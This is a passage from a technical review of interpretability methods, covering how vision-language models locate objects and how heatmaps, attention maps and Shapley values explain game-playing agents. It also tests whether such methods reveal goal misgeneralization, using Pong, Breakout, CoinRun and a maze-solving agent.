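The studies are compatible with a sequence in which the vision encoder's position code puts location into the image tokens, the language model transfers it to the object words, and later layers compare the two words according to their roles. Song and colleagues tested part of this sequence directly by copying in the image tokens from a scene with the objects swapped, which changed both the location information at the object words and the answer. No study has traced the process from the position code to the answer in one model.

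The accounts differ on how late in the model the image tokens still matter. Kang and colleagues found that swapping them had little effect after the middle layers. Cui, Prakash and colleagues could change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer through the image tokens until about layer 24 of 28. The difference may come from the questions. Kang and colleagues named both objects and asked for the relation between them, while Cui, Prakash and colleagues asked for the colour of a square that the question didn't name. The model may have to work out which square is meant and then return to the image for its colour.

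The two studies also differ on how widely the information is spread across the image tokens. In most of the models Cui, Prakash and colleagues tested, strips were enough to change the answer. In Song and colleagues' experiments, copying the objects with their strips changed 34.0% of answers in LLaVA-1.6, 11.6% in InternVL3.5 and 5.1% in Pixtral, averaged over all layers. Copying all the image tokens changed 62.9%, 69.1% and 51.2%. Pixtral's low average is less surprising, because Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that strips affected its answers only in layers 8 to 17. In the other two models, much of the information may lie outside the strips.

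It is also uncertain how well the language model can compensate for losing the vision encoder's information. Without that information, Qwen2-VL-7B stayed above chance on images of three coloured squares, but the models in the position-code study fell to chance on photographs. Both results could be right, because the two studies differed in their questions and in how they removed the information.

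All these experiments need access to a model's internal states, and the largest model tested has 14 billion parameters. The results don't show whether the much larger models of late 2026 locate objects the same way.

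## Moving the objects to test heatmaps of game-playing agents

Game-playing agents are good subjects for testing what heatmaps show because an experimenter can easily move one object in a game without changing anything else, which is hard to do in a photograph. The game stores every object and its coordinates and draws each frame from this data, so the experimenter can change one number, let the game redraw the screen and see what the agent does.

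### Three kinds of heatmap for agents

Many of these agents output a score for each action, which the policy turns into probabilities, and an estimate of future reward, called the value. A heatmap can explain either output.

The simplest maps show the gradient of an output with respect to each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these maps hard to interpret and blurred parts of the frame instead. Let $I$ be the frame, $A(I)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a soft round spot centred on the point of interest. The altered frame is

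$$I' = (1-M)\odot I + M \odot A(I)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The point's score is half the squared change in the action scores $z_a$:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(z_a(I) - z_a(I')\big)^2$$

A third kind of map is made by hiding whole objects. Software finds each object by comparing the frame with stored pictures, paints over it with the background colour, and records how the estimated value of each action changes.

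Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as adding "spatial uncertainty", because it spreads out the ball's pixels and makes the policy less certain of the ball's location. The blur spreads the ball evenly around its true place without moving it, so it doesn't test the effect of a new position, though it sounds closer to doing so than masking does. It also dims the ball, so the output may change because the agent no longer detects it. The heatmap score squares the change in output, which removes its direction. A blur that raises the output for "up" by 1 and lowers the output for "down" by 1 gets a score of 1, the same as a blur that does the reverse.

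### The Pong "kill shot"

Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that beat the built-in opponent in Pong more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching the agent play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

The researchers changed their minds after seeing the heatmaps. As the ball approached, the agent's paddle was bright but the ball was not. After the shot, only the ball was bright. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this particular opponent.

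This is plausible, but the maps also fit another explanation. The method blurs only the latest frame, and the agent has a memory, so it could have worked out where the ball was going from earlier frames. A dim ball on the map therefore doesn't show that the agent ignored the ball. An agent that replays memorised actions could have the same map as one that moves its paddle to meet the ball's expected path. Changing the ball's path or the opponent's movements would help to show which of these the agent is doing.

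Heatmaps did better in a test where people only needed to know where the evidence was. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that revealed an expert agent's preferred action, and trained agents to predict what the expert would do. The heatmaps helped non-experts recognise agents that relied on the hints. The cause was also positional here, because the position of a bright spot indicated the action. The heatmaps could show that the strip of hints mattered, but not which action each position stood for.

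### Forty-six claims from heatmaps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test such conclusions. In 11 of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that used heatmaps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers treated a bright area as something the agent was focusing on. Forty (87%) of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

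Two of those three tests changed the objects on the screen. In one, an agent seemed to have memorised positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so researchers added a pellet beside a route it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its old route. In the other, a Space Invaders agent usually shot from the left end of the screen. When researchers inverted the triangle of enemy ships, the agent kept shooting from there and failed to clear them. Some of the untested claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

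Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in the same form: a set of concepts is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They also distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
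| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Teleporting the player |

Most heatmaps rely on distortions, which produce images the game would never draw. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game itself but keeps whatever the claim is about. A fat-hand intervention changes its target but also changes something relevant that the experimenter meant to leave alone. The same move can be classified differently depending on the claim. Sliding the cup and plate together across the table preserves "the cup is left of the plate" but may not preserve "the cup is in the left half of the picture".

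To test three claims, Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which they could set every object's position. They made all three kinds of heatmap and measured an object's salience as the average heatmap score in a box around it.

### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces above the wall and destroys many bricks quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the tunnel's location suddenly became bright in the value map and stayed bright until the agent finished the tunnel. One possible explanation is that the agent has learned to recognise a partial tunnel and aim at it.

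If so, the tunnel should stay bright in the heatmap when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from the paddle could have caused this. To check, they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, and reflected the whole arrangement. The original pattern still didn't reappear around the tunnel.

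The bright spot depended on where things were on the screen. Neither the presence of a tunnel nor the arrangement of ball, paddle and tunnel can explain it alone, because the tunnel was still there after the move and the reflection kept that arrangement.

However, the test doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues measured the salience of the moved tunnel, not where the agent then sent the ball. The agent may have learned to hit one part of the wall, whether or not there is a tunnel. It may aim at tunnels wherever they are, but its action scores may be more sensitive to blurring in some places than in others. Or the unfamiliar layout may have disrupted the agent. Letting the game continue from the reflected position and recording the ball's path would help decide between these possibilities.

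Suppose both objects on the four-cell row shift one cell to the right. Masking would then single out the place model, because A would score 0 there and 1 in the other two models. But the place model's output is already 0 before anything is hidden, so the second heatmap adds nothing to what the output shows.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man. The agent's heatmaps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues tested the claim that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, which is possible because the game is so predictable that the same score tends to come up at the same point. They changed the displayed score in four ways:

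- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some degree over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. Yet the salience of the score display over time stayed close to what it was without the changes. In the object-hiding maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience was only 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but its table shows that three of the four are significant. These weak correlations may be partly artificial, because salience counted as zero after the agent died.

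The heatmap correctly marked the score display as important, since changing the display lowered the agent's reward. But it didn't show how the agent used the score. The drop in reward is consistent with the agent using the score to guide its route, but a score that counts down from 3,000 is also unlike anything in training and could have disrupted the agent in other ways.

The third claim was that enemies are salient when they are close to the player because the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first recorded each enemy's distance and salience over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer or farther away. The table shows the correlations between distance and salience. A negative number means nearer enemies were more salient.

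| Enemy | Hiding, normal play | Hiding, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(For enemy 2, the paper prints −0.298 in the first column, but the p-value it gives, 0.35, fits −0.030.)

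In normal play, the blur maps show a weak but clear correlation between distance and salience for all five enemies, so Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that the two are unrelated is too strong there. The correlation mostly disappears when the experimenters move the enemies, so distance probably wasn't the cause. Perhaps close encounters tend to happen in parts of the maze where enemies are more salient for some other reason.

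This result counts against the claim more directly than the Breakout test does. If the agent reacted only to nearby enemies, hiding a near one should change its action scores more than hiding a distant one. Still, the experiment did not measure whether the agent avoided the enemies that had moved closer.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to suggest hypotheses, not to explain behaviour. Their three case studies support that advice, but can't show how often claims based on heatmaps are wrong, because the claims they tested came from watching episodes for unusual, interesting or popular behaviour, and the experiments covered only two games.

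### Separate queries for content and location

Some researchers build agents that produce their own heatmaps. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, designed one that has to view the screen through four attention maps. A convolutional network turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key that describes its content and a fixed code for its location. At each step, the agent's memory produces four queries, each with a content part $q$ and a location part $q'$. The attention score of cell $(i,j)$ is the sum of two matches:

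$$\text{score}_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_h q_h K_{ijh}}_{\text{what}} + \underbrace{\sum_h q'_h S_{ijh}}_{\text{where}}$$

$K$ contains the content keys, and $S$ contains the location codes. The agent then receives an attention-weighted sum of the cells' contents and location codes, much as in a transformer. It can therefore search for an enemy by content to get its location, or query a location to find out what is there.

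With this design, the agent's median score across 57 Atari games was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for a strong network without the attention maps.

Mott and colleagues compared the two parts of each query in Enduro, a racing game. They coloured a cell red if the content part was larger and blue if the location part was larger. One query scanned the horizon using both, then switched to content once it began tracking a car. Another mostly followed the player's car and the score by their content. A third relied on location and attended to the road just ahead of the player. Mott and colleagues call this a "trip-wire" because the agent reacts when something crosses it. A blur map would miss an empty trip-wire, since blurring a uniform patch of road changes nothing.

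But the colours can mislead, because they compare the two parts within one cell, while softmax depends only on differences between cells. Suppose two cells both have a content part of 5, but the location part is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. The second cell gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much attention, entirely because of its location, yet both cells would be solid red because the content part is much larger in each. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing them would avoid this.

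The trip-wire also shows that a "where" query need not be a positional cause. The location part refers to a place on the screen that moves with the player's car. The agent must therefore keep track of the car's position in its memory, so the cause is at least partly relational. A query that always attended to the same spot would be just as blue, but moving the car would distinguish the two.

Mott and colleagues changed the screen in one test by pasting a fish into the submarine game Seaquest. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the pixels, the shot didn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent's response to fish isn't tied to the places where they usually appear, although the paper shows only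 one such sequence.

### One mask for "what" and "where"

*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) criticises maps like these because the bright spots don't line up with the objects. The usual convolutional layers process overlapping windows, so stretching their small output grid back to the size of the screen puts the spots slightly out of place. For an 84-pixel-wide screen and 8-pixel-wide windows that advance 4 pixels at a time, the paper's formula gives errors of up to 3.8 pixels from a single layer.

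Pham and Cangelosi solve this by using windows that don't overlap. A small network scores each window based on its content, and softmax turns the scores into a single mask. Ordinary overlapping layers come afterwards so that the agent can still learn efficiently. They report clear, accurate masks in all 57 Atari games, but they judged the masks by eye and did not move any objects to test them.

The mask shows only where the evidence is. The same network scores every window without a location code, so two windows with identical contents get identical weights wherever they are. An object's location can still affect the action through the later layers, which the mask doesn't explain. Mott and colleagues' maps are less precise, but their queries have a separate term for location.

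### Relevance on objects and background

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) summed the relevance of each object's pixels, averaged the totals over 50 inputs, and tracked these averages through training, rather than inspecting individual maps. "Attention" here means attribution scores, mostly from LRP, not the attention weights inside a network.

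How much relevance a heatmap puts on the objects depends heavily on the attribution method. In a custom version of Pong, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring each put more than 60% of the relevance on the background. LRP put a larger share on the objects, so Beylier and colleagues chose it as their main method. A map that concentrates on objects is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful, because an agent with a trip-wire does depend on a patch of background.

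They also tested whether the totals predicted behaviour. In Breakout, about 60% of the relevance fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks removed nearly all of the first group's reward and hardly affected the second group's. Changing the score display and the wall affected neither group. The heatmaps therefore successfully predicted which agents depended on what the bricks looked like, but this test doesn't show whether the agents also depended on where the bricks were.

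Another experiment shows how a position can influence an agent without appearing in the map. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, and the agents relied more on sensing their own joints and muscles than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where the buttons were and didn't need to look at them. When they trained other agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres, the buttons received significantly more relevance.

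The result supports their suspicion, but the evidence is indirect. The agents with moving buttons learned the task poorly, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the others. When Beylier and colleagues repeated the comparison with gradients, the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and see whether it still reaches for their old positions.

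Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that totals for objects may obscure relations such as distances. In their custom Pong, the opponent always tries to stay level with the main ball, so an agent could read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. A high total for that paddle wouldn't show whether the agent was using it as an obstacle or as a pointer to the ball. (The next section discusses a Pong agent that follows its opponent.)

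### Shapley values for agents

SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) works with whatever list of numbers describes the state of the game, and treats each number as a feature. In a grid, for example, the agent's row and column would be two features, so position can get its own scores.

SVERL can explain the probability of an action, the reward the agent will actually collect, or a prediction of that reward. For an action, the value of a set of features $C$ is

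$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s', a)$$

Here $\pi(s', a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s'$, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in $s'$ among all the states it visits that share the known features. Features outside $C$ therefore take realistic values instead of a neutral one. For the reward, the method calculates how much the agent would collect if it could use only the features in $C$ to act in the state being explained and then played normally.

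Shapley values can be calculated exactly only for small problems. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained neural networks to estimate them, a method they call FastSVERL. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, which is too large to calculate the exact values for comparison.

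In the large version, the hidden code has four letters, each A, B or C, and every cell of the board is a feature. In one example, the agent's next guess is CCCB. Its second, third and fourth guesses get most of the credit, and the first, AACA, gets none. Beechey and Şimşek call the first guess redundant because the later ones show that the code has one B and three Cs. But those guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue for the first guess rules out CCBC, by showing that the C in third place is correct. The scores don't show whether the agent chose CCCB without using that clue, the approximation is wrong, or the credit went to later guesses that the agent chose after seeing the clue.

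SVERL also has the same trouble with relations as SHAP had with the ball and paddle. Suppose a Pong agent moves up if the ball is above its paddle and otherwise stays still, and that it visits four states equally often:

| Ball's height | Paddle's height | Moves up? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 2 | Yes |

In the second state, the ball is at 2 and the paddle at 1. Knowing only one of these heights leaves the probability of moving up at ½, the same as knowing nothing. Knowing both raises it to 1, so each height has a Shapley value of ¼. The agent responds only to how the heights compare, but the Shapley values split the credit between them. If the gap between ball and paddle replaces the paddle's height on the list, the gap gets ½ and the ball's height gets 0.

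Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose adapting SVERL to explain recurring behaviours. In their hypothetical example, the distance to the vehicle ahead contributes +0.23 to a driving habit. This distance can have a score because it is a feature in their driving simulator, which gives the positions of other vehicles relative to the agent's car. But the simulator has no feature for the gap between two other vehicles, so if the agent decided to merge into that gap, the method would again divide the credit between the two vehicles' positions.

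Even listing the right relation doesn't prove that the agent uses it. A second Pong agent could have memorised the right action for each of the four states in the table. SVERL averages only over states the agent visits, so both agents would get the same scores, including ½ for the gap. Placing the ball at 3 and the paddle at 1, a combination neither has seen, could distinguish them. The agent that compares heights would move up, while the other would have no memorised action for that state.

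## Agents that pursue a place or a relation instead of an object

In Pong, an agent can read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which works as well as watching the ball until the opponent stops following the ball. Shortcuts like this can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill. An agent that gets stuck when its starting point moves has lost a skill, while one that finds its way to the goal's old location has not. To make the distinction precise, they calculate the probability that an agent is heading for some goal rather than following a policy without one. In a small grid world, this probability was 99.99% for a path to the goal's old location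 and about 7% for a stuck agent's path. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if its path is goal-directed and its reward is low, although *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this leaves "low" undefined.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, alongside a partner that always took the right route. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong route, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It still moved around obstacles skilfully, but its goal had become staying with the partner, which is a relation.

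### Why a place is an easy wrong goal

Training can't correct a wrong goal that earns the same reward as the right one. If a coin lies at the end of every training level, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward, and the network tends to learn whichever is easier. Langosco and colleagues expect the easier goal to rely on simpler features or to give the agent more frequent feedback. A place can be a simpler goal than an object, since an agent can keep moving right without recognising a coin.

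A few levels that separate the two goals may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this with a short argument. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and scale the rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent with the wrong goal loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so

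$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot 0 = \alpha$$

In practice, training stops within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training may produce an agent with the wrong goal.

In one experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, agents given ordinary training went to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another task the cheese usually lay on a dish, so the wrong goal was an object, and having the cheese away from the dish in 1% of the levels was enough to stop agents from pursuing the dish. This suggests that a place can be harder to unlearn than an object, though two tasks are too few to show it.

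The proposed remedy is to train more often on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come up more often. In the corner task, every version of this method worked when only 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. When such levels were even rarer, some versions failed, but the strongest, which could calculate the best possible reward for each level exactly, still worked at every nonzero share the researchers tested. In a more complicated task with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

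### Pong and the opponent's paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that Pong agents had learned a wrong goal based on a relation between objects. Their deep agents, trained from pixels, won by an average of 16.4 points, while people won by 14.6 and random play lost by 20.7. Heatmaps of such agents marked the ball and both paddles. This looks like sound play, because an agent should watch the ball, track its own paddle and aim past the opponent.

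The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and in the illustrated example, the agent couldn't return the ball.

The heatmap correctly marked the opponent's paddle, which the agent did depend on, but it didn't show whether the agent used the paddle's position to aim past the opponent or to find the ball. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 50, and the ball and the opponent are both at 70. An agent following either one moves up. If the opponent is stuck at 30 while the ball stays at 70, an agent that follows the ball still moves up, but one that follows the opponent moves down.

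Hiding the opponent is a form of masking, so on its own it is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent never saw a screen with only one paddle in training, and that alone might confuse it. An agent that had wrongly learned to follow the opponent would also have nothing to follow, so it would just look incompetent. Delfosse and colleagues therefore used a second version of the game, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Scores drop in this version too, which is better evidence that agents rely on the opponent's movement as a guide to the ball.

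### A policy that calculates relations explicitly

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the fault with agents of a different design, which they call SCoBots. These use concept bottlenecks, stages at which all information must take the form of quantities that people can understand. A SCoBot chooses an action in three steps:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as kind, size, colour, and position in the current and previous frames.
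2. It applies fixed formulas to this list to calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. It chooses an action from these numbers. A small neural network learns to do this first, and a decision tree then learns to imitate the network.

The tree can be read directly. In a skiing game, one SCoBot steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. In Pong, the chosen action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely not on the ball. The researchers then examined how the opponent moves and found a 99.6% correlation between the height of its paddle and the height of the ball over 100,000 frames of random play. They suggest that agents rely on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen.

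The tree describes only the SCoBot, so we can only infer that the deep agents use the same distance. The inference is reasonable because both kinds of agent failed when the opponent disappeared.

To fix the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent won by an average of 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against an invisible opponent. That was expected, because the agent never receives the opponent's position. Its score in ordinary Pong is more informative, because it shows that an agent can play well without using the opponent's position.

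The method depends on the list of relations. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the decision trees did worse in six of nine games. Versions that kept the neural network did significantly worse in only one, because a network can work out distances from coordinates by itself. So an unlisted relation can still affect a network's action, even when the network receives explicit relations. Their experiments read object positions from the game's memory. When they simulated detection errors (5% of objects missed, and typical position errors of 3 pixels), the network versions learned about as well as before in every game but one.

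### Agents and people on simplified games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later ran a larger set of tests in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, modifying more than 30 Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. To freeze the Pong opponent, for instance, they reset its vertical position to the previous value whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Most of their changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one modified version all the cars stand still.

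About 130 people each learned one of 15 games and then played a modified version. Their scores rose on 13 of the games, while most of the agents' scores fell sharply. Even IMPALA, which still averaged above the human level after the changes, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots with decision trees held up best, losing about 20% overall.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results rule out the explanation that the new versions are simply harder, but the agents may still be failing because the changes are unfamiliar. An agent that has only seen moving cars may behave unpredictably when the cars stop, whatever it has learned about crossing roads. A drop in performance also shows only that something in the change mattered. Freezing the Pong opponent breaks one relation, between the opponent's height and the ball's, whereas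 stopping every car changes the cars' positions, their speeds and the timing of the whole game.

### CoinRun and the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The levels are generated at random, but in training the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

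The agents often got the coin anyway, because it lay in their path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. Because success rates include accidental pickups, Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so they may not have ignored it completely. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it.

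"Go to the end" could still mean either "keep moving right" or "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues distinguished between them by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward during training and shares most of its layers with the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and it fell after the agent passed through. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding a coin made no measurable difference. A gradient heatmap of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

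This heatmap was a useful hint, because the wall turned out to affect the critic's estimate. However, it also highlighted the coin, which had no measurable effect. And it explained the wrong output for predicting where the agent would go, because a trained agent doesn't use the critic to choose actions.

A heatmap of the action scores might not have helped either. Suppose the score for moving right is 2 higher than the score for moving left, whatever is on the screen. Gradients, masking and Shapley values would then give every pixel an attribution of 0 for this difference, because no pixel affects it. The map would be blank, even though this preference carries the agent past the coin. Strictly speaking, the preference isn't a positional cause, because it doesn't depend on where anything is. The real agents also respond to obstacles, so their maps would probably highlight those. These predictions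 are inferences from how the methods work, and the experiments did not test them.

### What attribution found in an earlier CoinRun agent

Before anyone moved the coin, another team had studied a CoinRun agent with integrated gradients. They applied the method to a hidden layer instead of the pixels and grouped the layer's channels into features, so they could identify a bright spot on a map as a coin, a buzzsaw or an enemy moving left. The maps showed how these features affected the critic's estimate of whether the agent would finish the level. Coins usually raised it and hazards usually lowered it.

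The team confirmed part of this by editing the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other hazards hardly changed. When they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. For hazards, then, the maps had shown part of what caused the agent's behavior.

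They did not run a similar test on the coin, and they recognised that the attributions could be ambiguous there. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall:

| What is in view | First network | Second network |
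|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin alone | +1 | +3 |
| Wall alone | +1 | −1 |

The two networks have different heatmaps but behave identically in every level of the ordinary game. We can't tell, even from a correct map of the network, which of these differences training required or what the agent will do when the coin and the wall are apart.

The researchers who moved the coin later ran this same agent in their own levels. It ignored the coin too, and ran to the end unless it bumped into the coin on the way. When they repeated the attribution analysis in these levels, they found that the coin mostly no longer received positive credit. Its earlier credit may therefore have depended on its surroundings, such as the wall beside it. In one frame of the original study, the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98%.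 That shape was also next to a wall, which fits this explanation, although it is only one frame.

### Cheese or corner?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region at the top right. The larger the region, the more often the agents found cheese elsewhere, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

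Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these agents in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During training, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of the 5,239 mazes that had a decision square, the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide.

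Three distances helped to predict the choice. The agent was less likely to go to the cheese if

- the cheese was far from the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the walk from the decision square to the cheese was long,
- the cheese was far from the decision square in a straight line.

A statistical model using these three distances predicted the agent's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance to the corner contributed most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point.

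The straight-line distance from the decision square is the most surprising of the three, because walls make it irrelevant to the length of the walk. Mini and colleagues take its effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent. The evidence for this is thin, because the three distances are strongly correlated and the effect was inconsistent. When the researchers fitted the same model to 13 agents trained with different regions, a greater straight-line distance made the cheese less attractive in only nine, while the other two distances had the expected effect in all 13. There is also direct evidence for walking distance from an example in which a longer walk, with the other two distances unchanged, made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese.

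### Changing where the network locates the cheese

A layer halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location, wherever they put it. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze, a form of activation patching. When the cheese was in another place in the second maze, the agent's preferred move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%.

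The 11 channels therefore carry the cheese's location, but they also carry something else, because the second figure is not close to zero. The result is weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the values came from mazes with the cheese in random places, and by 0.88% when they came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%.

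The researchers could also steer the agent by hand. They set a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value at a chosen location, and the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer the agent to places far from its usual route to the corner. They measured success by the average probability, per step, of taking the direct route to the target:

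$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. In 13 by 13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are averages per step, so the chance of walking a long route without a wrong turn is much lower. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also locate the cheese in ways that the 11 channels don't capture.

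In another experiment, researchers recorded the layer's activity with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activity while the agent was running. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference instead had no effect. The difference from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The difference therefore represents cheese at a particular place, combining the object's identity with its position.

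Judging from this agent's behaviour, a masking heatmap would probably highlight the cheese at decision squares where the agent goes towards it, and highlight it less where the agent heads for the corner anyway. The heatmap could correctly show that the cheese mattered in one maze and not in another, but not that the difference came from the cheese's distance to the corner. The corner itself is harder to credit, because the picture still has a top right after the pixels there are covered.

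Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a different kind of heatmap, showing how their own maze agents behaved as the cheese moved. They kept the walls and starting point fixed, put the cheese in a different square in each of 122 versions of the maze, and coloured each square by how much reward the agent earned when the cheese was there. Agents succeeded with the cheese in more squares when they were trained with better methods or on more levels that separated the cheese from the corner.

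## How to audit an agent whose decisions depend on relations

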